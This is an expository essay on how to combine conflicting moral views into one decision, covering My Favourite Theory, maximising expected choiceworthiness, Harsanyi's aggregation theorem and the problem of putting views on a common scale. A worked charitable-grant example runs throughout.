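# Combining conflicting moral views into one decision: expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and moral foundations

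## Moral views, their weights and the numbers they supply

Rules for combining moral views turn several conflicting judgements about a decision into one choice. A moral view is any way of evaluating options morally, whether an ethical theory such as utilitarianism (on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare), one person's values or a group's values. Each view has a weight. The rule philosophers have defended at greatest length, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the views' judgements in proportion to their weights. Another rule, Nash bargaining, comes from economics, where John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two parties. A third family of rules uses scores for basic moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, which psychologists call moral foundations.

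Catholic theologians, including Bartolomé de Medina and Blaise Pascal, argued over close relatives of the problem of combining conflicting moral views in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but analytic philosophers took it up seriously only towards the end of the twentieth. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

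### One undecided person, or many decided ones

In an example from a book by MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could buy four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether the meal is permissible. The weight of a moral view here is Alice's credence in it, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from zero to one. Nobody has credences precise to two decimal places, and nothing in the book depends on exact values. MacAskill and colleagues think most people should spread their credence more widely than they do, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and overconfidence is common. People who claim to be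 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

Weights can also describe a population rather than one person's uncertainty. In a town of 1,000 people, 600 might hold one moral view and 400 another, all with certainty. The weight of a view is then the share of residents who hold it. These weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as Alice's, but hers measure how confident she is in each view, and it is not obvious that the same rule should apply to both cases.

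Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, illustrates the difference with simpler disagreements. If two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, each opinion is evidence, and it makes sense to estimate how likely it is to be open. If two others are planning a holiday together and one wants to ski while the other wants to snorkel, their opinions are not evidence of any fact, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either treatment. Someone who reads the town's 60/40 split as evidence of the moral truth will convert it into a credence, and the town then faces the same problem as Alice. The credence need not be 0.6, because, as Robinson remarks, a vote on physics would give us folk physics, and a vote on morality may be no more reliable. Someone who reads the split as a clash to settle fairly will think the four hundred are entitled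 to some say even if they are mistaken.

Much of the disagreement between the rules arises because a hypothesis that one person finds 40% likely cannot complain of unfair treatment, at least not in the same sense that a person can. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, still apply a political model to one person's moral uncertainty. They imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote.

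The word "combining" is also ambiguous among three operations, which Baum and Slavkovik (2025) separate in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, their analysis of machines that make moral decisions. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option within a single moral view. Their example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a social media site. The picture shows a naked child, but it is also in the public domain and a historical document. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the picture wins by two to one; if it scores each option by its most decisive consideration, the two can tie. Uncertainty aggregation works across possible states of the facts and across moral views, each with a probability. Choice aggregation uses many people's rankings to determine what the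 group should choose.

Alice needs uncertainty aggregation and the town, if it wants a compromise, needs choice aggregation. Both can take value aggregation for granted, since each moral view already has its verdicts. Baum and Slavkovik contend that switching from one kind of aggregation to another does not avoid moral commitments. A designer who polls the public instead of picking a moral theory must still decide whose answers count, how to elicit them and which procedure to apply to them, and those are moral decisions too. That seems right, and it applies to Alice as well, because her rule for acting under uncertainty can determine what she does with the £20 just as a moral view can.

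### A grant with three applicants

An invented example lets us apply every rule to the same numbers. A charitable foundation must give a single, undivided grant to one of three applicants. A runs a night shelter in the foundation's home town. B trains nurses who spend half of each year working in the town and half in clinics abroad. C distributes bed nets in a country with a lot of malaria. According to View 1, people owe most to their own community. According to View 2, a benefit counts the same wherever it falls. View 1 has a weight of 0.6 and View 2 a weight of 0.4, which can represent either a single trustee's credences or the shares of the foundation's members who hold each view.

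| | Weight | A: night shelter | B: nurse training | C: bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 17 | 40 |

Each number is an option's choiceworthiness on a view, meaning how strongly the view favours the option or how strong the reasons are for choosing it. How much information the numbers carry depends on their scale. At the least, they rank the options, with A above B above C on View 1 and the reverse on View 2. If they provide only a ranking, the scale is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order carry the same information. View 1's 10, 7 and 0 could then be replaced by 3, 2 and 1, or by 1,000, 2 and 1.

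On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. For View 1, the step from C up to B is 7 and the step from B up to A is 3, so B is seven tenths of the way from worst to best. For View 2, it is 17/40 of the way, which is less than half. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of a view's values by the same positive number *k* and add the same constant *c*, the new values represent the view equally well. For example, doubling View 2's numbers and adding 5 gives 5, 39 and 85, and the upper gap is still 23/17 of the lower one. So the 0 for the night shelter on View 2 means only that the shelter ranks last of the three, not that it is worthless. Calling one option twice as choiceworthy as another makes sense only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length does. The grant case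 needs only interval scales.

The two rows can't be compared until something fixes the size of one view's unit relative to the other's. View 2 has a spread of 40 and View 1 a spread of 10, but anyone may rescale either row, so these numbers alone don't show that View 2 has four times as much at stake. MacAskill and colleagues call two views unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say that a gap on one is so many times as large as a gap on the other. It is still disputed whether moral views are ever unit-comparable, and whether a rule for rescaling could be used instead where they are not.

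Some decisions need no such comparison. Jane is at dinner and would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare most likely has no moral value, which would make the two dishes equally good, but she gives some credence to the view that it does, and on that view the risotto is better. Switching from the foie gras to the risotto is therefore a Pareto improvement, meaning that it is better on at least one view and worse on none, and there seems to be no good reason to refuse one. The foundation has no Pareto improvement available, because any move from one applicant to another is a gain on one view and a loss on the other. All three of its options therefore lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier.

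The possibilities also include lotteries, which choose among the options at random with stated probabilities. The usual practice is to value a lottery, on each view, at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. A two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C is worth about 6.7 on View 1 and 13.3 on View 2. Funding B outright is worth 7 and 17, so it is a Pareto improvement on that lottery. An even chance of A or C is worth 5 and 20, so B is better than that lottery on View 1 but worse on View 2.

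### Why rankings are not enough

Rankings are easy for people to supply and raise no question about units, but they do not suffice. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual rankings of some alternatives into a complete and consistent collective ranking. He found that with three or more alternatives, no procedure meets all of four conditions that each look harmless, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) calls "startling". The procedure must work for every combination of individual rankings. If everyone ranks one alternative above another, the collective ranking must do so too (the weak Pareto condition). The collective order of two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail whatever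 others think.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, applied this framework to moral rankings. He considered accounts of ethics on which the moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer, and he relaxed Arrow's requirements by allowing incomplete rankings. Only one rule works for any rankings the advisers might hold, treats the advisers alike, and satisfies independence and two versions of the Pareto condition. It places one alternative at least as high as another only when every adviser does. In the grant case, this rule doesn't rank any applicant above another, because the two views disagree about every pair.

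Rankings omit how much better one option is than another, which matters when choosing a compromise. Both views rank B second, and View 1 would do so whether it gave B a value of 9.9 or 0.1. On View 1, B would be nearly as good as the top option at 9.9 but scarcely better than C at 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Amartya Sen's argument that a planner who ranks alternatives by social welfare may be justified in using more than rankings, for instance measurements of welfare that allow comparison between people. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. If they do have meaning, a rule can weigh one party's gain against another's loss, and the impossibility disappears.

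Interval numbers without a common unit are not enough on their own. If each view's scale can be stretched freely, the numbers for any two options show only which one ranks higher on each view, as a ranking would. A rule must therefore either compare units across views or give up independence by using something beyond the two options to fix each view's scale. Maximising expected choiceworthiness relies on comparable units, while the Nash solution measures gains from a reference point.

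### My Favourite Theory

The simplest rule is to do what the moral view with the greatest weight recommends. Edward Gracely proposed this in 1996, and it now has the slightly mocking name My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. In the grant decision, View 1 has the greatest weight and A is its best option, so the shelter gets the money.

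My Favourite Theory takes no account of stakes. If B rose to 9.9 on View 1, or C to 40 million on View 2, the shelter would still win. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a person who is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49% confident that it is much worse. She can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Refraining would be a minor wrong on the more likely view, while going ahead would be a grave wrong on the other. Under My Favourite Theory she should go ahead, which looks reckless.

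My Favourite Theory also can never choose an option that is second-best on every view. In MacAskill and colleagues' case "Susan and the Medicine—II", a doctor is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One treatment is right if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. Most people would want her to choose the third, but My Favourite Theory excludes it, just as it excludes B in the grant case whatever the weights.

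Another defect is that the result depends on how views are counted. Suppose the trustee realises that View 1 was really two views, one that includes commuters in the community and one that leaves them out. The distinction doesn't affect this grant, since both versions put A first and C last. She splits her credence equally between them, 0.3 each. View 2, still at 0.4, is now her favourite, so the money goes to bed nets, even though she has 60% credence in views that rank them last. Neither the applicants nor her confidence that community comes first has changed. Newberry and Ord give a starker example, in which someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in ethical egoism. Egoism wins because each variant of utilitarianism has only 9%.

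One could repair this by choosing the option most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. The shelter then has 0.6 in its favour before and after the split. This rule can differ from My Favourite Theory even without any splitting. Newberry and Ord imagine a diner, Kira, whose leading view, at 40%, permits only the pork pie, while two other views with 50% between them permit the linguine with clams. She should order the pie under My Favourite Theory and the linguine under My Favourite Option. But My Favourite Option still ignores stakes, and Kira may well feel that the views on which a pig's slaughter is a serious wrong should have more influence over her choice than the view on which she would only lose a little enjoyment.

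Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, after first fixing some smaller faults in it. If two options are equally good according to the leading view, the agent decides by the next view down. If two views tie for the lead, the agent may not follow the one she has violated more recently. This rule stops someone evenly split over abortion from sabotaging a clinic on Wednesday because of one view and punishing herself on Thursday because of the other.

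They reply that the objection is unjustified in assuming that more is at stake on View 2, because this compares units across views and moral theories don't include a rate for converting them. Gustafsson mentions total and average utilitarianism, which tell us to maximise the sum of well-being and its average respectively. If one unit of the average counts the same as one unit of the total, average utilitarianism will hardly ever influence a decision, and any other rate looks arbitrary. This is a fair answer to anyone who directly compares the 40 and the 10 in the grant case. It works less well for the doctor, who might follow My Favourite Theory by tossing a coin between her two leading options. The third treatment is then better than the coin toss on each view taken separately, without any conversion of units, provided that an even chance of an extreme wrong is worse than a slight wrong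 for certain.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed in 2014 that two views count as one if and only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nearly everyone will then have tiny credences in a very large number of views. Their example is Tracy, who is almost sure of prioritarianism (on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is) but unsure exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2% in utilitarianism, so under My Favourite Theory she must follow utilitarianism even where it conflicts with all 98 versions. Gustafsson replies that if the complaint is that the act is probably wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option, which can lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. If the complaint is instead that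 the 98 versions belong together, he argues, then there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping views, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This second argument seems too quick, since one may be confident that Tracy's 98 versions belong together without having a general principle for grouping other views. And by Gustafsson and Torpman's test, the trustee's two versions of View 1 count as separate views if she might ever have to decide about commuters, so the bed nets would still get the grant.

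Gustafsson has since abandoned My Favourite Theory, for a reason that does not depend on comparisons between views. Suppose someone is evenly divided between views X and Y, and knows that a new argument is about to raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. If the argument favours X, she will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on X and 1 on Y, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it favours Y, she will face the same choice with X and Y exchanged. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the risky option in either case. If X is true, the argument has a 0.6 probability of favouring X, so the expected value of her plan on X is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would give her 4. By symmetry, the same holds if Y is true, so she can know in advance that her plan has a lower expected value than always choosing the safe option, whichever view is correct.

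The argument also counts against My Favourite Option and several other rules that don't use exchange rates between views. Gustafsson still believes that such rates are arbitrary. But an agent who picks one, keeps to it, and maximises expected moral value will never adopt a plan that is worse in expectation on every view she has credence in, and he concludes that this approach might be the best available.

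## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Once an agent has fixed exchange rates between moral views, as Gustafsson recommends, she can average their verdicts. For each option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by that view's weight and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected choiceworthiness, and the rule is to choose an option with the highest total. If view *i* has weight pᵢ and gives option X a choiceworthiness of CWᵢ(X), then

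EC(X) = p₁ × CW₁(X) + p₂ × CW₂(X) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(X)

Suppose for now that the two rows of the grant table are comparable as they stand, so that one unit counts for the same on both views. The totals are:

- A (night shelter): 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- B (nurse training): 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 17 = 11
- C (bed nets): 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 16

The bed nets have the highest expected choiceworthiness, although View 1, which has more weight, ranks them last. Moving the money from the shelter to the nets loses 10 units on View 1 but gains 40 on View 2, which more than makes up for View 2's lower weight. Nurse training would score higher than the nets only if the trustee's credence in View 1 were above about 77%, and the shelter would rank first only if it were above 85%.

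Adding 100 to every number on View 2 raises all three totals by 40 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing the original View 2 numbers by ten gives totals of 6, 4.9 and 1.6, so the shelter ranks first. Finding a common scale for the units is a separate problem.

### The argument from uncertainty about facts

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues that we should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts, for which maximising expected value is the standard approach. It concludes that we should by default maximise expected choiceworthiness when choiceworthiness is comparable across moral views.

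They support the analogy by pointing out that we can sort the things people are unsure of in countless ways, such as into propositions about biology and all others, and that nobody uses a different decision theory when the subject changes. Making an exception only for moral propositions would be arbitrary.

If moral truths are necessary, the chance that utilitarianism is true is either zero or one, unlike a coin's chance of landing heads. MacAskill and Ord argue that someone can still reasonably have a credence between the two, and they give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different, yet someone who has never worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to $1 for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues concede that standard probability theory does not allow this credence, because it gives every necessary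 truth a probability of one. But anyone who wants to make sense of uncertainty in mathematics already faces that problem.

They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

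Elizabeth Harman argues that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do. She points out that we often excuse people who do harm because they were mistaken about the facts, but we blame a member of a Mafia family who kills innocent people for the family's interests, even if he is certain that he must. Her example concerns blame, however, and someone deciding what to do still has to choose between a small risk of doing something terrible and a large risk of doing something slightly wrong, even if she will be to blame for any mistake. MacAskill and Ord add that Harman and Brian Weatherson, who shares her scepticism, are attacking a moral "ought", while most people who write on the subject mean a requirement of rationality.

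Weatherson's own counterexample is about self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself, but the visit has no downside. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even though the visit might benefit him. MacAskill and Ord doubt that an hour of boredom has no downside. They change the case so that Bob has two equally long routes home, one of them past great architecture, and are willing to say that he should take that one. Taking the other route doesn't seem like much of an error to me, but very little is at stake for Bob.

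The other premise, that maximising expected value is the right response to factual uncertainty, has serious critics. Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possible results. MacAskill and Ord do not try to refute her. They say that if she is right about factual risk, we should adopt the risk-weighted version of their rule for moral risk too, since their main claim is only that we should treat both kinds of risk the same way.

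The choice between the versions matters in the grant case. A cautious trustee might start from an option's worse score and add the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. The shelter then gets 0 + 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, nurse training gets 7 + 0.4² × 10 = 8.6, and the nets get 0 + 0.4² × 40 = 6.4, so the trustee chooses nurse training. This calculation depends on which view gives each option its worse score, so it requires comparisons of level as well as unit, while the plain average requires only comparisons of unit. If we subtract 100 from all of View 2's numbers, the ordinary rule still favours the nets by the same margin, but the cautious trustee switches from nurse training to the nets.

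Another objection is that the conclusion is too demanding. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people who reject his argument should still give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. Giving therefore looks like a Pareto improvement, so a very short argument seems to settle one of the hardest questions in ethics.

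MacAskill and Ord think the two lines leave out a view. Someone who rejects Singer's argument will probably have some credence that she has more reason, all things considered, to spend the money on herself or her family, and on that view giving is a slight mistake. Whether she should give then depends on how much is at stake on each view. MacAskill and Ord estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400, and judge that common sense would require a person to pay this even to prevent a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning. If so, the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. At exactly ten times, giving has the higher expected choiceworthiness for anyone whose credence in his view exceeds one in eleven. They doubt that the ratio reaches a hundred, so someone with less than 1% credence may keep the money. They admit that these figures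 are rough, but the figures do show that the rule doesn't replace moral argument.

### A sensible option that no view puts first

In 1991 Frank Jackson described a kind of medical choice that has become a standard test for rules of this sort. In MacAskill and Ord's version, a doctor, Susan, thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures both. Susan knows that the third drug is not the best one for either condition, but she would be reckless to prescribe anything else.

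MacAskill and Ord give numbers for the case of the doctor and the chimpanzee, which has the same structure but involves moral instead of medical uncertainty. Susan, the doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and giving each of them half would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that Charlotte's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all.

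| | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Both views agree about the value of Anne's welfare, which gives them a common unit. Splitting the dose has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, and it would still rank first at any credence between about 4% and 98% that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing. My Favourite Theory excludes the split because under that rule Susan chooses the best option according to the single view she finds most credible, and neither view ranks the split first. Under the expected-value rule, she weights each option's value on each view by her credence in that view and adds the results, so an option that is nearly best on both views can beat one that is best on one and disastrous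 on the other.

Jacob Ross suggested that the problem of moral uncertainty is to decide which moral theory to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming at whatever it recommends. MacAskill and Ord use Susan's case to argue against this view. She is certain that splitting the dose is slightly wrong, so no theory she considers possible would recommend it.

Counting magnitudes also prevents a kind of circular trading. Ursula, another of MacAskill and Ord's characters, divides her credence almost equally among three views and follows My Favourite Option. She swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for a fourth option, A′, because two of the three views favour each swap. Yet all three views rank A′ below A. Each option has a single expected choiceworthiness, about 3 for A, 2.7 for B, 2.3 for C and 2 for A′, so an agent who maximised expected choiceworthiness would refuse the first swap.

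The rule does not necessarily favour compromises. In the grant case, nurse training is the compromise, and it loses. It can win at other weights, but only because it scores better on both views than some lottery between the shelter and the nets. If its score on View 2 were 11 instead of 17, no such lottery would exist, and nurse training would not win at any weights. It would still be seven tenths of the way from worst to best on View 1 and better than the worst option on View 2, which people looking for a fair settlement might well think was enough.

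### Harsanyi's theorem

The analogy with factual risk makes a weighted average look natural, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, makes it hard to avoid. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe his set-up, every member of a society maximises expected utility, and a social planner who does the same must respect their preferences. We can replace the people with moral views, and the planner with the ranking that guides the final decision.

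Each view must rank all lotteries over the options, and so must the overall ranking, in a way that satisfies four axioms due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
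4. Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse than Y.

A ranking that satisfies all four is equivalent to a ranking by the expected value of some set of numbers, and those numbers form an interval scale.

The remaining axiom connects the views to the overall ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it in two parts in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone (here, on every view), it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition on prospects, so it applies before anyone knows how a lottery will turn out. Given all these axioms, the overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its values on the separate views, with a positive weight for each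 view.

With two views, we can see why on a graph. Each prospect, whether an option or a lottery, is a point whose coordinates are its values on View 1 and View 2. Two prospects at the same point are equally good on both views, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. We therefore only need to rank points.

If two points are equally good overall, then by the axioms on lotteries, any lottery between them is just as good. The lottery's point lies on the straight line joining them, so points of equal overall value form straight lines. These lines are also parallel. If we mix both points with the same third prospect in the same proportions, the segment between them shrinks and moves but keeps its direction, and by independence its two ends are still equally good.

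Parallel straight lines mean that the two views trade off at a fixed rate. With multipliers of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, losing 2 units on View 1 and gaining 3 on View 2 leaves the total unchanged anywhere on the graph. The Pareto condition makes both multipliers positive. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, present the theorem with a weaker condition, that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The total is still a weighted sum under this condition, but the condition alone would allow a multiplier of zero or less.

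Anyone who wants a different rule has to give up an axiom. Buchak's cautious agents give up independence. Plain My Favourite Theory violates the Pareto condition when the leading view ranks two options equally and another view does not. If ties are instead broken by the next most credible view, the theory violates continuity. Stefan Riedener shows this in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, which adapts the theorem to rival accounts of what makes outcomes better or worse. Suppose the leading view ranks X and Y equally and both above Z, while the other view ranks X above Y and Z, and ranks those two equally. With the tie-break, X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. But any lottery between X and Z that gives Z some chance, however small, is worse than Y on the leading view, and so worse overall.

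The Pareto condition is more open to doubt for people than for moral views. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve compared a sure 20 units of well-being for each of two people with a gamble that gives one of them 31 and the other 10, with each person equally likely to get the 31. The gamble has an expected value of 20.5 for each person, so it is better by the Pareto condition. But both possible outcomes are unequal, and an egalitarian would have accepted some loss of well-being to prevent that. If the two numbers are instead the values that two moral views assign to one action, and a trustee is unsure which view is right, nobody ends up worse off than anybody else, and the objection has no obvious counterpart. The theorem therefore gives firmer support to the undecided trustee than to the divided foundation.

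The numbers that the theorem adds up represent each view's ranking of lotteries, and they might not measure how much value the view assigns to an outcome. For instance, if a view ranks prospects by their expected square root of value, the overall ranking adds up square roots. To address this, Riedener proposes defining the size of a difference in value by how much it counts in choices under uncertainty. This is reasonable, but it is a decision about how to use the word "value". Someone who measures value differently could accept every axiom without accepting that we should add up value as she measures it.

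### One multiplier, two ingredients

A view's multiplier can reflect both our credence in the view and how much we think is at stake on it, so the multipliers alone don't tell us the credences. In the grant case, we used 0.6 for View 1 and 0.4 for View 2, whose numbers ran from 0 to 40. If we divide View 2's numbers by four, so that they run from 0 to 10 like View 1's, we must raise its multiplier to 1.6 to keep the same overall ranking. One trustee might arrive at 0.6 and 1.6 because she has 40% credence in View 2 and believes that four times as much is at stake on it. Another might have about 73% credence in View 2 and believe that the stakes are equal, since 0.27 and 0.73 are in about the same ratio as 0.6 and 1.6. The two trustees would agree about every grant and every lottery over grants.

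So once we have chosen how to write down each view's numbers, the theorem fixes one multiplier for each view, but it leaves open how much of the multiplier is credence and how much is scale. The axioms also don't require the multiplier to reflect a person's credences or the number of members who hold the view. A trustee who gave View 2 a multiplier of one millionth would satisfy all the axioms.

Riedener separates the agent's credences from the scale for comparing the views by asking her to rank imaginary options as well as her real ones. In the imaginary options, the probabilities of the views are given, as if God had used an unpredictable quantum device to determine which view is true. Because the agent knows these probabilities, her rankings of the imaginary options fix the scale. A further axiom ensures that her real and imaginary rankings differ only because the probabilities do, so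 we can then work out her credences from her real rankings. The method is mathematically neat, but I am less sure that many people have settled opinions about how to rank the imaginary options.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

The theorem as I have stated it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, though the views differ in what they value. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) drops that assumption and studies what happens when two parties, such as a couple or two countries, jointly build a machine to act for both of them.

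His example has a robot dividing a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake on seeing red and Bob the whole cake on seeing green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that arrangement.

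A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry out this arrangement. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie by colour, one owner can expect no more than 20.

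Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must evaluate each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. Over time, the party that better predicts the machine's observations gains more influence over its goals. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

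The 27 each may not be a real gain. If the true probability of red is *q*, Alice can expect 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*), and no value of *q* makes both of these as large as 20. Alice and Bob both welcome the arrangement only because at least one of them is wrong. Someone who thinks this kind of agreement deserves no respect will keep the fixed weights and reject the Pareto condition for such cases. The conflict also arises beyond the cake example. Zuber (2015) studied a wide class of preferences under uncertainty and found that a Harsanyi-style aggregation was impossible unless everyone maximised expected utility and held the same beliefs.

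None of this matters for the trustee with divided credences, since she has one set of beliefs about malaria and homelessness and uses it whichever moral view she is considering. The foundation's members may well disagree about how many deaths the bed nets would prevent, and they cannot assume that 0.6 and 0.4 will suit every later decision.

### Views that do not fit

Some moral views distinguish acts that are required from acts that are admirable but optional. MacAskill and Ord argue that most accounts of this distinction cause no trouble for maximising expected choiceworthiness, because they base it on something other than the strength of one's reasons, such as whether the act deserves praise. On a harder account, there is more reason to do the admirable act than the alternative, although both are permissible. MacAskill and Ord would give the admirable act a higher score. We can then use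 the rule to find which act is better supported, but we need a separate theory of what is permissible.

Absolute prohibitions are harder to accommodate. In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. On an absolutist view, lying is wrong however many lives it would save. No finite negative value for lying can represent this, because enough lives would outweigh it. If we assign lying a value of minus infinity instead, any credence in absolutism above zero is enough to forbid the lie, which is an extreme case of domination by a high-stakes view. Absolutism also violates continuity, at least if it forbids any risk of lying, because no lottery that includes a chance of lying could then be better than doing nothing.

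MacAskill and Ord would rather treat such a view as only ranking the options, but they do not extend this to every view that recognises constraints. If a view allows killing one person to save ten thousand but not fewer, we can set the wrongness of the killing equal to the value of ten thousand lives and apply the rule as usual.

The formula doesn't work for a view that only ranks the options, because different numbers can fit the same ranking and produce different winners. If View 2 only ranked the three applicants, we could write its ranking as 0, 17 and 40, and the nets would win. We could equally write it as 0, 1 and 2, and the shelter would win with 6, against 4.6 for the nurses and 0.8 for the nets. For views like this, MacAskill and Ord use a voting method instead of the expected-value rule. They accept that the rule also doesn't apply when a view has magnitudes that we cannot compare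 with those of other views.

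## Putting moral views on a common scale

The bed nets won the grant because we treated one unit on View 1 as equal in value to one unit on View 2. When we divided View 2's numbers by ten, the shelter won instead, although View 2 still ranked every applicant and every lottery as before. Without a common scale, the winner depends on the arbitrary choice of units for each view.

The trustee therefore needs an exchange rate. Let *k* be the number of View 1 units that one View 2 unit is worth. The totals are then 6 for the shelter, 4.2 + 6.8*k* for nurse training and 16*k* for the nets. The shelter has the highest total if *k* is below about 0.26, nurse training if *k* is between about 0.26 and 0.46, and the nets if *k* is higher.

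Economists have long faced the same difficulty with people's preferences. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that Alice and Bob can each have an interval scale based on their preferences among drinks, but this doesn't give meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. One response is to look for further facts that would make such comparisons true. Another is to rescale everyone's numbers by a fixed rule and defend the rule as fair.

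### Looking for a real comparison

Some moral views seem comparable. Two versions of utilitarianism might agree completely about human welfare and differ only over whether animals count. The value of saving a human life then gives them a common unit, as Anne's welfare did in the case of the doctor and the chimpanzee. People also compare moral outlooks in ordinary speech, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong but Jane thinks it is an abomination. MacAskill and colleagues take such examples as evidence that moral views are at least sometimes comparable.

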